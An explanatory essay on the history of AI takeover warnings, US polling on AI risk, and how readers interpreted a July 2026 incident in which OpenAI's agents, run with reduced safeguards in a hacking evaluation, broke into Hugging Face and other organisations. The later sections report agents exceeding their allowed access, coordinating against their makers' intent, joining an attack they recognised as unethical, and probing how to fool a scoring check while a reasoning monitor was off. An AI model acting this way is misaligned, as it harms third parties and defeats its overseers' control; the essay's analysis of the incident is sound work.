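Researchers who warn of an AI takeover worry about a very capable system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. They mostly don't think the system would have to be conscious, or hate anyone, to be dangerous. The physicist Stephen Hawking made a similar point in 2015 when he said that the real risk was "competence", not malice. A system trained to score well on some measure of success might learn to raise the score in ways its developers never wanted. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more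 computing power and no risk of being switched off, so a system with a harmless-sounding goal could still have reason to acquire resources and resist correction.

Such a system needs no body and would probably do best by giving people no reason to fight it. Someone who knows only the stock story may therefore look for the wrong signs. When they hear that an AI system has misbehaved, they may ask whether it was conscious or meant harm, and stop worrying if the answer is no.

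### The warnings, from 1960 to 2025

The public has feared thinking machines since the first computers. When the press saw a pilot model of a computer designed by the mathematician Alan Turing, they found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb", according to Oxford University Press (2018). Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the warning its modern form in the journal *Science*. He wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave the example of a machine that learns to win war games by a scoring rule, which might win on points while sacrificing everything its owners cared about. In 1965 I. J. Good added the idea of an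 intelligence explosion. A machine better than humans at every intellectual task could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed both arguments at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). His best-known example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which turns the whole world into paperclips. It destroys people without malice, because it can use the atoms in their bodies.

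Warnings became front-page news in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No major company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

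Three more warnings followed in 2025. In April a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research. In one ending they kill nearly everyone, and in the other the United States slows down in time to keep control. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its argument. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

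*AI 2027* is both a warning and a piece of fiction, and the only one of these with a year in its title. Kokotajlo's best guess was already 2028 when it came out. In late 2025 he was talking about 2030, and the group's new forecasting model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. In spring 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier. A reader who remembers only the title may count the scenario as a false alarm if 2027 passes quietly. Yudkowsky and Soares avoided this problem by giving no date.

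It is unclear how much of this reached the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes the 2023 extinction statement as the most successful attempt so far to win attention, but expresses doubt that talking about extinction can build a mass movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) blames the movement itself, arguing that for years people concerned with AI safety spoke mainly to researchers, executives and policymakers, and preferred long blog posts and private meetings to the mainstream media.

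### "That's science fiction"

The first common reason for dismissing these warnings is that they sound like a film. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* makes this objection to Bostrom. It argues that AI shows no hint of general intelligence, and compares it to an eagle's eyesight, which is far better than ours but no threat to us. It calls the paperclip story "very early science fiction", borrowed from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a 1797 poem in which an enchanted broom floods a house.

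A good argument for this view is that a warning with an exciting plot may spread whether or not it is true. Bostrom himself has written of a "good story bias" that makes people overrate scenarios with a strong plot. Researchers grow up on the same films as everyone else and may not notice when an idea came from one. The Royal Society adds that imaginary robots can distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about people.

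All this is a reason to check the argument, but it can't show that the argument is wrong. Wiener used *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* in 1960 too, because the broom does exactly what the apprentice told it to do and he doesn't know how to stop it. City AM also wrongly says that Bostrom expects machines to be hostile, which is the stock story. Its objection about ability is better, but that depends on what AI can do at the time. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by March 2026, 28 per cent of Americans had used AI to write something for them and 27 per cent had used it to analyse data.

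### "That's marketing"

The second reason for dismissal is that AI companies gain from frightening people. The standard example is GPT-2, a program that could write plausible paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

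In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He mainly criticized academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and turned the promised wonders into horrors, which still left readers with the impression that the technology was immensely powerful.

Companies do have motives to exaggerate. Warning that a model might end the world makes it sound powerful, which could attract investors, and strict safety rules could keep smaller rivals out of the market. Talk of extinction also draws attention away from complaints about copyright or working conditions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the extinction statement while his company was raising billions of dollars to build more powerful systems.

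But the motive doesn't apply to everyone. Wiener and Good were writing decades before there was an AI industry to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the companies from building their main product. Warning that a product is dangerous would also be an unusual way to sell it. Tobacco companies, which knew much more about the harm they were doing, spent decades denying it. OpenAI worried that human spammers would use GPT-2 and never claimed that the program would take over. It also said it was trying out a cautious way of releasing models before it had a dangerous one. Still, people remember that a company raised the alarm over a program that turned out to be fairly harmless.

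The accusation that AI warnings are marketing is a reason to discount what a company says about its own model, but not to ignore outsiders, who made their arguments publicly long before the companies repeated them.

### Opinion before the incident

By 2025 Americans were already worried about AI, and their worry was growing. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 adults online at the end of June 2025, and Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 by phone in March 2026. Because their methods differ, the table compares each pollster's results only with its own earlier ones.

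| View | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 37%, March 2025 | 43%, June 2025 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34%, December 2024 | 47%, June 2025 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| AI is likely to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
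| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |

In the YouGov poll, more people were very concerned about misleading video and audio (63 per cent) and dependence on technology (50 per cent) than about extinction (16 per cent). The rise from 37 to 43 per cent is barely larger than chance could produce, since each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points.

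In the Quinnipiac University poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to explain the worry, and the result does not suggest that only people who have learned about AI from films are afraid of it. However, people rated their own knowledge, and those who claimed to know a great deal may have been mistaken.

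These figures make it harder to detect the effect of any later event. Opinion was moving before July 2026. The share of Americans expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in 11 months, and if it had kept rising by a point a month, it would have reached

55 + 5 = 60 per cent

by August 2026 without any incident. Only a rise beyond that would suggest that the incident mattered. Some questions also had little room to move. Eighty per cent of Americans were already very or somewhat concerned about AI in March. A pollster would do better to watch the share who were very concerned, which stood at 38 per cent.

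### What people expected an accident to do

People who worry about AI have long discussed *warning shots*, accidents that do limited harm but alert the public to a greater danger. In 2022 a summer research fellow at Stanford looked for lessons in Three Mile Island and published an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where much of this discussion takes place. The essay put numbers on its conclusions:

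- 95 per cent that a warning shot can influence the public quickly and strongly
- 90 per cent that earlier discussion (including fiction), media coverage and attitudes to those responsible matter more than the size of the accident
- 85 per cent that campaigners are much more likely to benefit if they belong to a broader political coalition
- 80 per cent that new laws will be ineffective by default

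The fellow admitted that these figures came from about 50 hours of work on a single case and rested more on prior beliefs than on the evidence. The 90 per cent figure seems much too high, since nobody can tell from one accident which of its many features mattered most. The forecast of weak legislation was more cautious and fits what happened to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Others doubted that an accident alone would serve as a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people will take a disaster as a warning only if they already have an idea of what it would mean, so campaigners should persuade them beforehand rather than wait for one. In the comments on that piece, a reader quotes Yudkowsky's observation that many Americans responded to COVID-19 by turning against vaccines. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* (2026) asks whether a society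 with such poor sources of information can still recognize a warning shot.

*Preparing for a warning shot* (2026) is more hopeful. It predicts that a visible failure will change which worries sound reasonable, so that politicians can discuss an AI system acting against its makers' wishes without sounding abstract. It notes that smaller incidents, such as models deceiving researchers in tests, had already influenced the debate.

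*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* guesses that a warning shot might raise a sceptic's estimate of the chance of doom from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and complains that this is still not much. In terms of odds, though, it is a large change:

(1/99) ÷ (0.1/99.9) ≈ 10

The sceptic would have treated the accident as strong evidence and would still be 99 per cent sure there will be no catastrophe. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction could justify expensive precautions, but few people campaign for something they think is 99 per cent likely to be unnecessary.

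### Should campaigners commission a film?

The Stanford fellow's most unusual advice was to prepare the public with fiction. If *The China Syndrome* had primed Americans for Three Mile Island, then a realistic film about an AI takeover, or an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, might prime them for an AI accident. The essay also suggested using people's suspicion of big technology companies.

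Funding a thriller to make viewers react more strongly to some future accident could easily become manipulation. The campaigner who pays for it is trying to influence how viewers judge evidence that doesn't exist yet, and the film might frighten them about an accident that deserves little alarm. The usual defence is that all political art tries to persuade, and that the makers of *The China Syndrome* were open about their opinions on nuclear power. It works only if the thriller's backers are equally open about who is paying and why.

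However, openness could backfire if an accident followed. People inclined to dismiss AI risk as science fiction could point out that those who believe in it had commissioned science fiction about it, and people who suspected marketing would have a list of donors to investigate. Some might even suspect the people behind the film of foreknowledge, as happened to the organisers of Event 201.

The plan might also backfire, because an implausible film could make the danger seem less likely, as *The Day After Tomorrow* did for some of its audience. A realistic takeover, in which software quietly gains influence while everyone is pleased with it, is hard to film, so a studio would be tempted to add a robot. The Royal Society thinks that trying to control public stories about AI is "neither achievable nor desirable", and would prefer more varied writers and stories. But some experts at its workshops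 thought that fear of nuclear power had done some good, because it made people in the industry take safety seriously.

*AI 2027* comes close to what the essay described and avoids some of these problems. It was signed, presented as a scenario and published with the reasoning behind it, so readers could argue with the forecast as well as enjoy the story. It also reached at least one powerful reader without a studio's help, as the American vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read it.

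## How was OpenAI's July 2026 security incident read?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share models and datasets. The break-in seemed to be the warning shot that people who worried about AI had been discussing. People soon disagreed about what had happened and why OpenAI was telling them about it.

### From the break-in to the reports

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse. The models ran as *agents*, carrying out long series of actions without a person approving each one. Some went beyond the test and attacked systems outside the company.

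| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 July | Agents reach outside systems and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without naming a source |
| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI's security staff investigate an alert and connect their agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a group of outside investigators publish separate reports |
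| 25 September | OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack on the company "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model was behind the attack and had reported it to the police. Even in this first account, it said the attack matched an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story on 20 July, before the public knew whose agents were responsible.

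The next day OpenAI (2026) took responsibility for what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Five weeks later it published its full account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which tests what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own analysis at the same time, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

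The September notice covered much more than that attack. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI was contacting organisations whose security its models might have bypassed, whose services they might have disrupted, or whose websites they had filled with unwanted posts, which the company called "agent spam". The models had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to an AP story in Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

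### "Skynet Day"

The AP article that ABC7 carried on 26 July began with the joke that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, had warned us. It dated "Skynet Day" to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, when the news frightened people. The agents had broken into Hugging Face eleven days before that. The reporters compared the escape to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* learning to open a door, and to HAL reading the astronauts' lips in *2001*. Further down, they wrote that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

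A reporter at Fortune (2026) wrote that the announcement sounded "more science fiction than a technical report". One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that it was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied that it was the plot of the third film.

The AP also quoted Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities. He had told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". Anthropic is one of OpenAI's main competitors, but people with no stake in that rivalry said similar things. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom called the incident the clearest warning shot so far. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last.

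The event looked much more like the experts' warnings than like *The Terminator*. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests they hated anyone or wanted to rule. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared them to Bostrom's paperclip machine. He accepted that OpenAI had asked the models to hack and removed some of their restraints. But he told people who said the AI was therefore only following instructions that "that's how misalignment was always going to work". *Misalignment* here means pursuing a task in ways the system's makers did not intend.

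The comparison with Skynet gave sceptics something easy to refute. The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted the AP's line about Cameron early in his reply and later reassured readers that "Skynet isn't about to gain sentience". He was right, but the warnings from Wiener to Bostrom never depended on sentience. One of Newport's readers pointed this out in a comment that also used the paperclip example. Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* mocked press coverage in which the AI "escaped confinement" like a creature from the *Alien* films, though Bode found the event itself fascinating.

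OpenAI stopped the tests and deactivated the main model, so the incident was also not an AI takeover in the sense of humans losing control for good. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as this one did, and one that has left its owner's servers and is trying to evade human control. In a second post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he quotes a caution from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no training in good behaviour. If so, the attack could not show that such training fails, and people who claimed it did might "look foolish when more evidence comes out".

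### "A PR announcement first"

Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* collected reactions from people who thought OpenAI was advertising. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the statement "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He wrote that if he had committed a hacking crime, lawyers, not marketers, would have drafted his press release. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, found the presentation "a little too clean" because both OpenAI and Hugging Face came out of it looking good. OpenAI could display a frightening ability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open collaboration.

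The statement gives them some support. In the headline, OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address" the incident, which is an odd way to describe a company's response after its product broke into another company's servers. The statement includes a chart of how well recent models perform at hacking and invites security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. It contains no apology, although Hugging Face, the victim, had apologised to its own users five days earlier. OpenAI also described the model mainly responsible as a "pre-release model" even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which led several commentators to guess that it was the company's next product. A week later OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

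OpenAI also called the event important before explaining it. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson calling it "an important moment for AI safety". The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

Hugging Face had reason to promote *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander points out that its business benefits when developers use them. The company had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it used an open-weight Chinese model. Its chief executive then shared posts that credited that model with a "heroic stand". According to Alexander, the model had only examined the records after the attack, when the agents had already achieved their goal.

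None of this means the companies invented the attack. Martin Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, pointed out that Hugging Face disclosed it five days before OpenAI's statement and did not name OpenAI. He also couldn't see what OpenAI would gain, since he could hardly imagine a worse headline for the company than "dangerous AI escapes lab". He added that it would have been strange for Hugging Face to praise an open-weight model if the aim had been to make such models look unsafe.

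The order of the two announcements is the best part of his argument. Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew whose models were responsible, so it could hardly have been advertising them. Its later remarks are weaker evidence, because by 21 July the two companies were working together and OpenAI's statement included a friendly quote from Hugging Face's chief executive.

Casey Newton made a similar case in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, after Bluesky users told him the story was marketing. He replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models and had not noticed for several days, and that the police were involved. He also considered a more careful version of the claim, in which OpenAI presents a real security failure as proof of how capable its models are. He doubted that any benefit from this could outweigh the damage of being known for a model that attacks other companies.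 Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Alexander thought OpenAI's pause in some training was the best evidence against a stunt, since a company was unlikely to invent an incident that delayed its own products. He promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI turned out to have needed to stop for other reasons. In August the company confirmed that it had paused one stage of training on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

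People who call the incident a "publicity stunt" usually combine two claims. The first is that the attack did not happen or that OpenAI staged it. The second is that OpenAI described a real attack in a way that made its models look impressive. Alderson's point about dates counters only the first claim, while the chart and the missing apology support only the second. An expert quoted by Live Science made this distinction when he advised people to "separate the technical evidence from the marketing narrative". Hutchins evidently accepted that the attack happened, because he thought the real story was how recklessly OpenAI had run its test.

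Alexander wondered whether OpenAI came forward because the police were already investigating and might have traced the attack to the company. That motive would make the announcement less admirable but give readers another reason to believe it.

### The model or the company?

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that the companies were shifting blame. He summarised their message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". He called this "very good storytelling" and said it worked because journalists on deadline had to be fast.

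News organisations supplied the word "rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's statement of 21 July. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the idea to the company, then quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." Klingebiel's criticism fits the rest of the statement better. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths", and said much less about the people who had set up the test and left it running.

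The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio developed this criticism after the August reports. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, he argues that OpenAI removed the models' restraints, gave them impossible tasks, left them a way out and did not watch them. He describes them as less "rogue" than "off leash". He also objects to portraying the agents as 1,200 conspirators, because nearly all of them were copies of a single model, and running a model 1,000 times can repeat one mistake 1,000 times. He worries that people will imagine an intelligence emerging in the machine and overlook the human decisions behind the incident.

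Many others thought the main problem was a badly supervised test. According to Newport, "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness". The researcher Stephen Casper told Scientific American that the test seemed "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". A *sandbox* is an isolated environment for running software. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released the incident records he had requested and that its answers revealed "improper sandboxing".

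In October the journalist Eoin Higgins combined the supervision and publicity readings in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). He wrote that the agents had not been cheating or hacking but were "not properly restricted", and he blamed reporters and researchers for "mindlessly repeating AI company ad copy". To show how far the story had grown, he cited a widely shared blog post that described several AI "civilizations", and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, who wrote that the agents had "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack".

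Some commentators blamed OpenAI without treating the models as harmless. The safety blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, described "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of the misalignment. Newton took a similar view when Bluesky users told him there was nothing to worry about because a program has no intentions. He agreed that talking about a model's motives can let its makers off too lightly, but he thought the attack showed both that OpenAI was responsible for its models and that it did not fully control them.

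### Did the models learn it from science fiction?

Another of Newton's critics said the main model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi." On this view, the model had merely acted out a plot it had read. Newton thought this was more irrelevant than wrong, because a company whose data is being stolen will not care where the thief got the idea. He mentioned the term *hyperstition*, for an idea that comes true because people spread it. He wrote that if stories about dangerous AI can make AI dangerous, "that should make us more worried, not less".

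A language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing, including stories about machines that escape, so fiction could in principle contribute to the accident as well as to the reaction. That would be a new role for fiction, since *The China Syndrome* could affect how people saw Three Mile Island but could not cause the stuck valve there.

The evidence so far points to more ordinary causes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training that had rewarded increasingly complex forms of cheating. OpenAI also thinks the agents' unauthorised messages grew out of training models to work together. The paper does not mention science fiction. To test whether science fiction had an influence, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such stories and compare how often they broke the rules.

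### What the later reports settled

The reports leave no serious doubt that the attack happened. Hugging Face had reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events before it knew the source, and the outside investigators read OpenAI's records of what the agents did. But several parts of OpenAI's early account changed.

| | Early account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | "Pre-release" (21 July) | Never intended for release (28 July) |
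| What the agents wanted | The answers to the test (21 July) | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked (26 August) |
| First signs | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally (21 July) | Another team had seen related activity in late May (26 August) |
| Others affected | Four accounts, and a few more in other tests (28 July) | More than 100 organisations notified (by 26 September) |

The figures in the last row are not directly comparable, because the September figure covers the models' activity far beyond the Hugging Face attack, including spam (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). A day before the September notice, Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that outside researchers had found attacks OpenAI had not disclosed, including on Australian government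 sites and the University of New Mexico.

These changes count against the idea that OpenAI exaggerated the event to impress people. The company did make the model sound like a coming product, but it understated how many outsiders its models had affected and how early its staff could have noticed. A company seeking publicity might gain from one spectacular break-in, but it would gain much less from telling 100 organisations that its software has been interfering with theirs.

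Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had impossible tasks and already knew how to produce the answers, so the popular story of a model that hacked a company to steal the answers was also not quite right. These agents believed the scoring would also check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, and they attacked Hugging Face to find out how to fool that check. OpenAI says its version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

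The evidence best supported the supervision reading. OpenAI admitted that the system it uses to monitor its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. It thinks the system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it based this on the version in use in August, after weeks of studying the incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. In later trials, giving the model the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get reduced its likelihood of attacking the systems around it by a factor of up to 100 or more.

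According to Newport, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also been warned before the attack that its methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and that some staff were unsurprised when one happened. OpenAI says that the leaders handling an earlier security problem on 5 July did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. The people who needed the information did not have it, as with the Davis-Besse memo before Three Mile Island.

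But the reports contradict Higgins on what the agents did. He wrote that they were coordinating as instructed, but OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. A few refused, which also makes it harder to see the agents as 1,000 repetitions of one mistake. The attack would not have happened if the agents had kept to their task, though better supervision could also have stopped it.

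Lieu's description was closer to the findings than Higgins acknowledged, though misleading. One agent did assign work to many others, but the report does not describe an election. Some agents did sacrifice themselves, in that they risked failing their own test to gather information for the rest.

The outside report leaves some questions open. Its authors spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but Fortune (2026) notes that the company had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the authors say they noted in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own report. Most of the evidence of poor supervision therefore comes from OpenAI's admissions, which are fairly believable because they are embarrassing but may leave out other failures.

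By August, OpenAI itself was calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying it "should never have occurred". People who had worried about AI for years could take this as an admission, while those who suspected marketing could point out that the company was still publicly saying how powerful its models were.

### How common was each reading?

No one has measured how the public read the incident. Alderson's impression was that most commenters thought it was a marketing stunt. Straight Arrow found that the national media had mostly repeated the companies' version. Newton described replies on a single social network, and Newport received more emails about the incident than about any other recent AI story he could remember. Each saw a different group of people, and those who post comments or write to a columnist are unlikely to be typical of the public.

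Many people read the incident in several ways at once. Hutchins thought OpenAI was both advertising and reckless, and thezvi thought the test was badly run and the model dangerous. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called the episode a "Rorschach test", which suggests that each person had to choose one reading. A survey that made people choose between "warning" and "publicity stunt" would miss these combined views.

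## Did opinion, law or policy move after the July 2026 incident?

Americans' answers to general poll questions about AI hardly changed after the Hugging Face break-in. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response to the incident. The incident also features prominently in two lawsuits.

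### Questions that pollsters repeated

A poll can show the incident's effect only if the pollster asked the same question before and after it. A poll published after the incident may rely on interviews from before it. Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the Pew Research Center interviewed people in June for an AI survey it published in mid-September. Gallup conducted the interviews for *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) in May. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its interviews for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 19 July, two days before OpenAI took responsibility, and Roser was still using that wave in mid-November.

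Three repeated surveys reached people after the announcement. Quinnipiac University released one on 30 September, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers another from the same month. The interviews for Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* began before the announcement and finished after it.

| Pollster | View | Earlier result | Latest result | Latest interviews |
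|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55%, March 2026 | 53% | September |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39% | 17 to 20 September |
| Rutgers | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | About 46%, late 2024 | 46% | 5 July to 1 August |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19%, late 2024 | 30% | 5 July to 1 August |
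| Annenberg | AI's impact on the country over ten years will be negative | 42%, February and March 2026 | 39% | 16 June to 19 July |
| Annenberg | Oppose new data centres in their area | 49%, February and March 2026 | 61% | 16 June to 19 July |
| Pew | More concerned than excited, against more excited than concerned | About 2 to 1, 2021 | 52% to 9% | 22 to 28 June |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39% | 4 to 11 May |

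Only the Quinnipiac question has a clear reading on each side of July. If each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, the margin on the difference between them is

3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points

so the true change since March was probably somewhere between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 2. Had the rise that Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded over the previous year continued, the figure would have reached about 61 per cent by late September, but it came in 8 points lower. This doesn't mean that the incident reassured anyone. Two polls make a poor trend line, and the March figure may have been high by chance.

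The Reuters/Ipsos rise of 3 points from August to September is also within the margin of error. Even if it is real, it is weak evidence of the July incident's effect, because the August poll was also taken after the incident. September's figure was the highest since the question began in March, so no earlier month can have exceeded 39 per cent. But Reuters gives no values for March to July, so the change from July to August, which would be the most useful number in the series, can't be calculated.

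Average confidence in AI stayed flat in the Rutgers survey, but it fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. These changes span more than a year and a half, so the incident can't explain most of them. The researchers could learn more by comparing people who answered before 21 July with those who answered afterwards, though they would still have to allow for the use of online volunteers instead of a random sample.

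### Questions that pollsters asked once

Pollsters asked many new questions about AI's dangers in the autumn. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports on a survey that Public First conducted for *Politico*. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes one by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) covers a third, by Ipsos.

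| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for *Politico* | 13 to 15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17 to 20 September | Slowing AI development | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
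| Quinnipiac | September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | September | Greater worry | 52% people using AI to do harm, 33% autonomous agents |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9 to 13 October | "High risk" from the growth of AI | 73% hacking of secure systems, 65% loss of many jobs, 33% human extinction |

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

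These results show that the public is worried, but not that it has become more worried. In June 2025, 43 per cent of people told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, 30 points below Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, but the two polls are not directly comparable. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" humanity's survival, which is easier to agree with. YouGov also polled people online, while Quinnipiac polled them by phone.

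Question wording also explains much of the spread among the autumn polls. Someone who is very concerned about extinction but thinks it unlikely would be counted in Quinnipiac's 73 per cent but not in the 33 per cent who saw a high risk in October.

### Why did the repeated questions move so little?

The flat results would make sense if most people had dismissed the incident. The closest test of this is a *Politico* poll, in which about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important. Martin Alderson's impression that most online commenters thought the July incident was a stunt is therefore a doubtful guide to public opinion. The poll is an imperfect test, though, because it asked about executives' warnings rather than the break-in, and a sincere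 executive can still be wrong.

Dismissal on this scale would not hide a large effect anyway. Suppose the incident had no effect on the 26 per cent and raised the share expecting more harm than good by 10 points among everyone else. The national figure would have gone up by

0.74 × 10 = 7.4 points

which is far more than the Quinnipiac results allow.

A ceiling effect is a better explanation for some questions than for others. Americans already wanted caution long before July. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) found that 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach by December 2025. When Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, there was little room for any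 event to have raised the figure. But only 55 per cent of Americans had told Quinnipiac in March that they expected AI to do more harm than good, so that figure had plenty of room to rise. On a similar Gallup question, the share fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025 before rising again, which suggests that opinion can still change.

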